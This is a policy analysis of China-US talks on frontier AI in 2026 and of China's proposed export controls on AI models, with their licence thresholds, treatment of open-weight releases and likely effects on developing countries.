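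China's cheap models bring it influence abroad and take income that American companies need to pay for their next generation of models. They may also discourage new entrants more effectively than a treaty would. A finance minister who can get a model six months behind the frontier for free will struggle to justify spending billions on training a worse one. China could keep the number of frontier developers small this way without asking any country to give up its right to develop AI. But a government that fears dependence on Chinese models may still pay for its own, as Taiwan is doing.

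Beijing's recent offers fit this strategy better than a policy of keeping model weights from other states. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The group includes the United Arab Emirates and India, the neighbour with the most reason to use shared AI against China. China risks little by making the offer while Indian developers are far behind, so the offer is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if they came close to catching up.

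A formal ban looks like a poor trade for China because it would restrain perhaps half a dozen states that might otherwise train frontier models, while offending well over a hundred developing countries that could not. Those countries would give up little in practice by signing. But Xi has warned them about a "new historical injustice" in AI, and a treaty that named China among the exempt countries would look very much like one.

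### An invented example

These considerations could lead the same government to opposite decisions at different times. The numbers below are invented to show how a decision could change.

Suppose Beijing must decide whether to restrict a new Chinese model or let the developer publish its weights. Restriction brings two gains. It avoids some loss of security, because attackers and hostile states do not get the model, and it keeps whatever advantage comes from having a model that others lack. It also has two costs. China forgoes the influence that it would have won by giving the model away, and it forgoes the damage that a free model would have done to American companies' income. Restriction pays if

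security loss avoided + advantage kept > influence forgone + damage to rivals forgone.

| Invented scores | China well behind | China near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Security loss avoided | 2 | 5 |
| Advantage kept | 1 | 4 |
| **Gain from restricting** | **3** | **9** |
| Influence forgone | 3 | 3 |
| Damage to rivals forgone | 3 | 1 |
| **Cost of restricting** | **6** | **4** |
| Better choice | Publish | Restrict |

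When China is well behind, its model is not very dangerous, and withholding it protects little because better models exist elsewhere. China loses almost nothing by publishing it, and doing so hurts American companies that charge for something similar. Near parity, the model can do more harm, and few others can match it. Free release also does less additional damage to American companies, because a Chinese company could win their customers by selling a model as good as theirs. Influence stays at 3 in both cases, assuming other countries are about as grateful for a free model either way.

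The example makes the model more dangerous and has China catch up at the same time. If only the danger rises, from 2 to 5, and China stays well behind, restriction gains it 6 and loses it 6, so it has no reason to prefer either choice. If China catches up but the danger stays at 2, it gains 6 and loses 4, so it does better by restricting. With these numbers China's rank matters more than the danger, though a different set could easily reverse that. China's choice would also change before it reached parity. If all four scores moved in a straight line from the first column to the second, it would switch to restriction three-eighths of the way along.

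A model's danger depends on what it can do, while the advantage it gives a country depends on how it compares with other countries' models. A Chinese model released in 2027 could be more dangerous than any model today and still be seven months behind the best American one. Releasing it openly could then do serious harm to China's security, even though China would still have strong commercial reasons to publish it.

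The example also ignores what other countries do. If an American company published an equally capable model the next day, a Chinese restriction would neither avoid the loss nor keep the advantage. Each government therefore has less reason to restrict publication unless it expects the other to do the same, which is the best argument for a deal between them. But a joint rule against publishing dangerous weights would change Chinese business far more than American, because the best American models are already closed, while Chinese companies publish some of the most capable weights available for download.

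The calculation also leaves out what Beijing would lose by breaking a principle it has repeated for three years. Nobody can measure security and influence on one scale, and a single number hides the difference between a likely small loss and an unlikely catastrophe. A government can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones, which favours caution when the danger is uncertain. The state and the developer may also want different things, because Moonshot AI has to find customers and the Chinese government has to worry about hospitals.

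The example's main limitation is that it concerns China's own models. It does not directly show whether Beijing would gain by stopping India from training a model, because withholding Chinese weights would not stop India from training one and might even push it to try.

### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023 Xi and President Biden agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI. A large American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

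The Geneva talks are evidence against a shared interest, at least at that time. Two states will not cooperate to stop the spread of a danger that one of them does not consider serious. Sullivan thinks the Chinese found warnings about loss of control abstract because they were more interested in using AI throughout their economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the frontier as it claims. He told the newspaper that the heads of China's top AI laboratories have complained of too little computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up. If Remler is right, China concentrates on applications partly because it has no choice, and what its diplomats said in Geneva is a poor guide to what they would want if China caught up.

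The two countries' one agreement in 2024, reached in Peru in November, was to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. It applied to their own conduct and placed no limits on other states.

According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration had little interest in continuing the dialogue. That changed in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Remler said the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Mythos plausibly made both governments take the danger more seriously, but it also reminded Beijing how far behind it was. In the invented example, those two changes have opposite effects.

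Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" for AI, which he wanted mainly to keep advanced models from non-state actors. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he spoke of the "common well-being of the international community" and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

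Bessent's remark is the clearest official statement from this period that the two powers should jointly keep AI from a third party, and it came from the American side. It covers only the narrowest of the three aims. Beijing could sign such a protocol without contradicting anything it has told developing countries, because no state claims that terrorists have an equal right to develop AI.

Chinese scholars hoped for practical talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded that the summit had given AI talks a more pragmatic framework. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested that the two sides exchange experience on AI's social effects, such as youth unemployment, and discuss chips in separate meetings so that the atmosphere improves. Separating chips from the AI talks would suit Washington but would be a real concession from Beijing, whose delegates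 had immediately raised export controls in Geneva.

In June, however, Bessent said the biggest American risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This doesn't contradict his concern about terrorists, since a government can fear both terrorists and a rival. But it is hard for the United States to build a partnership with China to keep others out if it sees China as the greatest danger.

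### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted Washington to keep its chip restrictions because he saw a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Guo Jiakun objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation.

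Beijing rejected a slowdown that would have left China behind. The exchange leaves open whether it would accept one that bound both countries equally and lifted the chip controls, because Amodei had not offered that. Trump also objected that a slowdown would help the other country, but his rejection was broader. He called efforts to make his administration slow down AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

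Xi came to Washington later that month, and the two governments formalized the promise made in May by agreeing to a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the governments did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

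The channel would help most with accidents. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

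Only the deliberate attacks have much to do with non-state actors, and even then the channel would be used after the attacker had the model. It could still make later work on prevention easier, because officials who have to explain to each other how a gang obtained a model will learn something about how each country guards its weights. Yet they could report incidents for years without discussing whether another state should be allowed to train a frontier model.

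The two governments described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Bessent said that future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo presented the dialogue as a step towards a fairer global system with a central role for the United Nations. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

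Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the two sides expected to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". The exchange could matter because a rule to keep dangerous models from non-state actors needs some agreed way of deciding which models are dangerous, and shared tests would be a start. China and the United States could also use such tests to decide which models to withhold from other states, though Bessent did not suggest this.

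Six days later, the United States issued its restrictions on renting chips through overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The two countries were therefore in a new dispute over the means of training frontier AI when their presidents met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report carried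 in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two positions leave room for a bilateral deal, because Trump objected to global rules and Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, although Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented them as opposites.

China's account of the meeting left out the American chip restrictions, which was a change from Geneva. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising, because Beijing was emphasising the broader direction of relations. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a less cooperative motive in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She believes that China badly needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as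 its best hope of doing so. If she is right, Beijing's friendliness about AI safety is partly a way to get more chips and close the gap with the United States.

The most concrete result concerned the military. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As in Peru two years earlier, the two powers were limiting their own conduct, but this time the only public evidence was an American official's account.

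### No third country named

In the public accounts of these talks, neither government named another country that should be kept from frontier AI. Bessent spoke of non-state actors, and Xi spoke of safety risks and human control. In Shenzhen, Trump said that Iran must not have nuclear weapons, but he made no similar statement about AI.

If Chinese officials did want to keep India or Japan out, they would have good reason to say so only in private, since a leak would damage their standing with the governments they have been courting. What they say in public is therefore weak evidence of what they want. Washington would have similar trouble explaining such a plan to Tokyo. But private talks do sometimes leak. People who attended the Geneva talks said the Chinese had wanted to discuss American chip controls, which hold back China. The attendees did not mention any discussion of other countries'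 ambitions.

Beijing's actions would be better evidence that it wants to limit new entrants. It might object to a large sale of American chips to India, withhold model weights from one government while supplying another, or ask Washington to restrain an ally's AI programme. A joint Chinese and American standard for licensing the export of weights would also be evidence, because it would restrict friendly governments as well as criminals.

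The talks have produced little evidence on this question. The September agreement called for the next exchange by the end of November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither government appears to have published results from a separate session. After the summit, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel and that its scope was still unclear.

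Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies. The United States, the host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. India, Japan, South Korea, France and Saudi Arabia are all members and are among the most likely new entrants, so any proposal at the summit to keep new entrants out would need their consent.

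## What would China's own export controls on AI restrict?

On 16 October 2026, about five weeks before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring Chinese companies to get a licence before sending their most advanced AI models abroad. The proposal, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Beijing proposed these restrictions after three years of criticising other governments for withholding technology. For most of that time, it had little AI that those governments needed.

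### How AI came onto the export list

The catalogue dates from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, when China promised to open its trade but listed technologies it would still hold back. One part of the catalogue bans the export of some technologies, and a much longer part restricts the export of others, according to CSET's (2025) translation. The entries originally had nothing to do with security, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese research body on export controls. That changed in 2020, when the ministries added many advanced technologies.

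The additions to the catalogue included algorithms. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Once the algorithms were in the catalogue, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, needed Beijing's permission to include them in a sale.

The ministries also remove entries, and in December 2023 they cut the catalogue from 164 technologies to 134. Han Kun Law Offices (2024), in *因时而变*, considered the cut good news for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad.

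In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, China's Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by the country's economic planning agency then resulted in its reversal. The government stopped the American purchase only by using its power to review investments after the parties had signed.

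In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's most powerful models, citing national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government listed the bar on 22 June, and the bulletin of 6 July listed its withdrawal. Although the bar was brief, it showed officials in Beijing that Washington could cut foreigners off from AI models as well as chips.

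In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. It cited three people familiar with the discussions, two of whom said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Two also said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever come into force. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster called the report suggestive but far from conclusive. He pointed out that nobody can limit the use of weights already on someone else's server, so the companies were presumably discussing what to remove from a model before publishing it, or whether to publish it at all. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported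 on 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

The Manus affair had already given the ministry a reason to act before the American ban in June. The July talks came after the ban, so they could still have been a reply to it.

### Six bans and seventeen licences

The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Beijing law firm's guide to the draft (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. The draft also covers five technologies in biomedicine and 12 in solar power.

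The AI bans mostly concern security in a narrow sense. They cover AI for attacking computer networks, and AI for generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection. Companies also could not export high-performance agents built specially or mainly for national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

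The licence requirements affect far more of ordinary business. They cover the core technology of the largest or best models, agents that plan and carry out long tasks with high accuracy, and AI that helps find security holes in software. Both defenders and attackers can use this last kind of AI, which is presumably why the ministries chose a licence over a ban. Other entries cover computing clusters, the design of some AI processors and memory chips, and tools for detecting AI-generated content. The list also includes minority languages, a surprising entry according to ChinaTalk.

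A company would also need a licence to export a model it had trained on "important data", even if the data itself stayed in China. China's internet regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The ministries seem to assume that the model's weights retain some of the data's content, or some of the ability gained from it.

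The draft contains two exceptions to the important-data rule. A company may ignore important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. It may also ignore important data that makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data it used, if the important data did not substantially improve core research abilities in the relevant field, the company took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), 0.1 per cent would be 20 billion tokens. That is a lot of text, so the other conditions would probably decide most cases.

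### What counts as an export

Unlike a shipment of gallium, an AI model can serve customers abroad without leaving a server in China, so the ministries needed a rule for when a model has been exported. On the day of the announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that a transaction falls under the controls if it moves restricted technology out of China.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
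|---|---|
| Paid connection (API), website or app | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already published | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |

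A customer who pays to use a model through an application programming interface (API) never gets the weights, so the ministry does not treat API access as an export of the model. The firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that this exemption would not protect a company that also sent the customer controlled files or technical documents. The firm also notes that the ministry has not defined a "lightweight" version. A company could shrink a restricted model until it fits on a laptop, but it is unclear how much of its ability the model would have to lose before the exemption for lightweight versions applied.

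A company that hands over a model's weights is exporting technology, even if it keeps the copyright. Copying the weights to its own data centre in Singapore also counts as an export, but the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable and would allow an automatic licence. Automatic licences would also be available when a Chinese company has its chip designs manufactured abroad, helps set international standards, or does joint research using foreign resources.

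Under the open-source exemption, models whose weights are already public would fall outside the controls, but publishing a new restricted model would count as an export, and the developer would first need an automatic licence. The ministry promises that such exports can go ahead more or less as soon as a company reports them. The Chinese text qualifies this promise with 基本 ("largely" or "basically"), which the English version in Global Times omits. The qualifier may only be official caution, but it would also allow for an occasional refusal.

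The rules described above will apply after the ministries finish revising the catalogue, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of any of the 40 technologies have had to register before the export, including for exports they had begun but not completed. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses a technology in China for use abroad, and when a technology in China comes under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry may add other cases.

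ChinaTalk sees the rule on foreign owners as a response to the Manus affair. The ministry would now learn of a similar sale before it closed, and under the final rules the parties might need an export licence. ChinaTalk also says that moving the company's registration abroad would no longer help it escape. That is probably right for technology still in China when the owner changes, but the rule is less clear for a start-up that moves its engineers to Singapore and builds its product there.

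Exporters must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at roughly what price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suspects this part is meant for technology that companies publish or share within a corporate group, since few companies otherwise give away valuable technology without a contract. ChinaTalk could find no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

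### Do the model thresholds apply separately?

The draft's most important licence requirement for frontier AI covers the core technology of large models, including the weights and much of what Chinese developers keep private even when they publish weights, such as source code, important checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and methods for training and running models more efficiently. The draft sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten.

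News reports differed on whether the thresholds apply only to models trained on important data. The *Straits Times* described a restriction on models that were both trained on important data and had either at least two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. On that reading, a company that had used no important data could export a model of any size. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the *South China Morning Post* described models trained on important data and models above the thresholds as two separate groups. KSL also reported the size and ranking thresholds without tying them to any kind of data.

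Meeting any one of the three thresholds is almost certainly enough to require a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk both concluded this after working through the Chinese text in detail. The law firm adds that the exceptions for important data apply only to the important-data test, so a company that qualifies for an exception may still need a licence because of its model's size. The bans also support this reading, because the entry on core data has no size threshold in any of these accounts, and the entry on important data looks like its milder counterpart.

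As a result, a huge model could need a licence because of its size, even if it was trained entirely on public web pages. A small medical model could also need one if its developer had trained it on health records that officials classed as important.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without specifying which ones. A model could qualify on overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide. Rankings often differ, so a model that is tenth in one may be twentieth in another. A cheap model of middling ability could also make the list because many people use it.

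### Which models would need a licence?

No Chinese model appears to have reached the compute threshold, since the largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter threshold would affect models that already exist. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts four with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

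A model can pass one threshold and stay far below the other because of how Chinese developers save computing power. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design in which the model has a great many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the parameters in use. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use per token × number of training tokens.

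By the usual naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

| Model | At least 10^26 FLOP? | At least two trillion parameters? | World top ten? | Would its core technology need a licence? |
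|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Ninth in one ranking in September | Yes, except what is already public |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes, except what is already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes, except what is already public |
| DeepSeek V4 | No | No | Depends on the ranking | Only if it makes the top ten |
| LongCat-2.0 | No | No | Depends on the ranking | Only if it makes the top ten |

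Moonshot has already published the weights of Kimi K3, so a hospital in Brazil could keep downloading them. But Moonshot would need a licence to sell its unpublished training code to a foreign company. Alibaba would also need a licence to give a foreign customer any unpublished weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, but not to serve that customer through an API.

DeepSeek has no model above two trillion parameters, so V4 would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten on some measure or had been trained on important data, which outsiders cannot check. V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, so a top-ten place for overall performance is doubtful. A place for training efficiency or worldwide use is more plausible. The same conditions would apply to Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained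 on domestic chips*.

The parameter threshold will probably cover more models soon. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just under the limit, but while licences are automatic, the paperwork is less of a burden than a worse model.

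### The American figure

Earlier American rules used the same compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above it. His administration used the threshold again in January 2025, in the rule that also capped chip sales to most of the world. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, also uses it.

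The Chinese ministries knew about the January rule. 赛迪智库, a Chinese government think tank, translated its main provisions in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), hoping to help the authorities, and the translation is on a Commerce Ministry server. The ministry says it drew on common international practice in drafting its own controls. It did not name a country, but the shared figure of 10^26 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

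When Biden signed the order, 10^26 was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and in October 2026 it was about five times that of the largest Chinese models. Both governments set the threshold higher than the compute of any model their companies were known to have trained, so that it would apply to the next generation. Without the other two thresholds, which the Chinese ministries added, the core-technology entry would not apply to any known Chinese model today.

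The rules that use the figure also differ. The 2023 order required a report but no permission. The January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration scrapped, required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models but did not restrict open-weight models. That suited American companies, which had little wish to share their best models' weights.

Under China's draft, a Chinese company would need an automatic licence from the state to openly release a restricted model, even if the state almost always granted it at once. An American company needed no permission to publish its weights under the January rule. But China's draft would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through an API, whereas Washington briefly barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at all. For a business in Jakarta that only wants to use a model, the American bar was much harsher than anything in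 the Chinese draft.

### Misuse, trade secrets or leverage?

The Commerce Ministry justifies the AI controls mainly by the danger of misuse. It says that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that the controls are meant to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Beijing has raised both concerns publicly since 2023, and it was discussing them with Washington that autumn.

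The ministry's explanation fits the bans on attack tools well but fits the controls on general-purpose models poorly. A criminal who wants a Chinese model is most likely to download one or use it through an API, yet the ministry would license open releases automatically and leave APIs outside the controls. If the government thought a model's weights were too dangerous for criminals to have, it would be unlikely to approve their publication as soon as the developer filled in a form.

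The top-ten test is even harder to explain as a safeguard against misuse, because it measures a model's rank, not its danger. Suppose a Chinese model ranks tenth in the world and can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. If a better model comes out the next week, the Chinese model drops to eleventh and may no longer need a licence, though it is just as useful to the amateur. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets but would be odd if it were to control dangerous tools.

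Protecting trade secrets explains much more of the draft. The controls on core technology cover the training methods and source code that Chinese developers keep secret, and the automatic licence lets them keep publishing what they choose to. ChinaTalk puts frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters among the entries that seem mainly about intellectual property. It adds that Xi does not separate intellectual property from security. In 2020 he told a study session that protecting it affects national security.

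But companies already have good reasons to guard their secrets. A licence requirement makes a difference when a company wants to sell and the state doesn't want it to, as with TikTok's algorithms in 2020 and Manus in 2025. The draft therefore best protects the state's interest in keeping advanced technology Chinese, sometimes against the wishes of its owners. It does little about distillation, the method that American officials accuse Chinese companies of using. A foreign competitor could train its own model on a Chinese model's answers through an API without anyone needing a licence.

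Some observers see the draft revision as an attempt to gain leverage. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, an article from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, presented it as a counterattack against the American blockade on chips. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance", because AI, solar power and biotechnology were industries where China had a growing edge. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a research firm, told KSL that the revision could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

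Beijing has used export licences for rare earths as leverage before, and ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that the rest of the world depends on. But the draft gives Beijing little leverage over AI for now, because threatening to withhold a model works badly if the customer has already downloaded it or can buy access to it. If the ministries had wanted the strongest threat, they would have controlled APIs, since a Chinese company can cut off an API overnight.

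The draft would, however, make it easier for China to gain leverage later. The ministry could stop granting automatic licences for open releases, or refuse them for one country's data centres, without writing a new catalogue. It is already collecting a record of who buys which technology and for what purpose. Chinese officials could find all of this useful in the next dispute over chips, even if they did not plan it.

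### Can Beijing square this with equal rights?

In the same replies to reporters, the ministry answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technology freely. It says it encourages open source and supports the efforts of countries in the Global South to build their own AI abilities. It also promises members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July, extra convenience and support when they need Chinese technology for training people, sharing technology or writing rules together.

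This is a good answer when it comes to *using* AI. Under the draft, foreign governments, companies and students could keep using even the most advanced Chinese models, and could adapt any that Chinese developers published.

China's claim is weaker on *developing* AI, if that includes training at the frontier. Training code, checkpoints and chip designs are more useful for building a frontier model than a finished model is, and Chinese companies could no longer sell them without a licence. A new entrant could perhaps get some of this knowledge through joint research, which qualifies for an automatic licence if it uses foreign resources. A wealthy Gulf state might manage that by offering data centres, but most developing countries have much less to contribute.

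A Chinese official could reply that an equal right to develop AI has never obliged anyone to hand over trade secrets. Even the UN resolution that China sponsored called for technology transfer only on mutually agreed terms. Washington has also pressed other countries to restrict their own sales to China, while the draft covers only technology leaving China, and the official could argue that blocking another country's sales is a more serious obstruction than refusing to sell one's own technology.

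That distinction is fair, but it does not justify everything Beijing has said. Washington also restricts the sale of its own companies' chips, and Beijing condemns that as technology denial. The Commerce Ministry now defends its controls by saying that all the major economies have them to varying degrees. An American official could defend controls on Nvidia's chips in the same way. Beijing's later complaint about overstretching national security is easier to defend, but it makes the dispute about how much withholding is too much, and each government will think the other withholds too much.

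The promise to WAICO members creates a smaller problem with equality. If members get licences more easily, two countries with the same need could be treated differently because one has joined an organisation based in Shanghai. Biden's chip rule also favoured partners, far more drastically, and the Chinese preference may only mean faster paperwork. It still fits poorly with a principle that is supposed to apply to every country, whatever its political system.

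The draft is weak evidence that China wants to keep other states away from the frontier. It makes open release easy, and any government can obtain published weights. But the draft also sets up a way to decide which weights may leave China, which any agreement to keep them from other states would need. The general rules in the catalogue's 2023 edition already list China's international treaty obligations among the grounds for banning an export. If Beijing joined a nonproliferation bargain on model weights, it could start to enforce that bargain at home by adding an entry to the catalogue.

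### After the comment period

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version, so the bans and licence requirements remain proposals while registration continues. A long wait would not be unusual, since the previous major revision took almost a year to go from a draft on 30 December 2022 to a final version on 21 December 2023. During that time, the ministries removed more entries and, after hearing from industry, narrowed or clarified some of the new ones on advanced technology, according to Han Kun. AI companies may get similar changes this time, and the undefined top-ten test is an obvious candidate.

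Early reports suggest that registration is not stopping releases. On 22 October an account belonging to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But state media had good reason to reassure foreign customers, and two successes in six days are weak evidence of how officials would treat a more dangerous model. Developers have a reason to publish large models quickly, because weights published before the rules take effect would fall outside them.

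## What do Chinese open models and aid let other countries build?

Open-weight models are the one part of China's offer to developing countries that has clearly been delivered. Chinese companies publish them for their own commercial reasons, and anyone with the hardware can use them today. The Chinese state has yet to deliver most of what it offers, including training places, regional centres and the new organisation in Shanghai.

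### What comes with the weights

If Zambia's health ministry downloaded a Chinese open model, it would have a permanent working copy. It could run the model on its own servers, keep patients' records inside the country and train the model further on local medical notes. It would pay for chips, electricity and engineers, but no fee per question. The model would keep working even if its developer went bankrupt or China and Zambia fell out.

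That independence covers only the version on the ministry's servers. If the developer keeps its next model private, or Beijing refuses to let it publish the weights, the ministry's model falls further behind every month. The ministry could switch to an American or French open model, but would have to repeat the adaptation and testing.

Without the training data and code, the ministry's engineers also cannot retrain the model from the beginning. They will struggle to find out why it makes mistakes in Bemba, or whether someone trained it to favour certain answers. Such training is a real concern with Chinese models, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Further training can remove some of the resulting evasive answers, but only those the engineers notice.

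The weights also come without chips. The rough costs below assume that a chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H200.

| Task | Computing needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model with 14 billion parameters | One chip | About $26,000 a year |
| Run Kimi K3 | 16 chips, in two servers of eight | About $420,000 a year |
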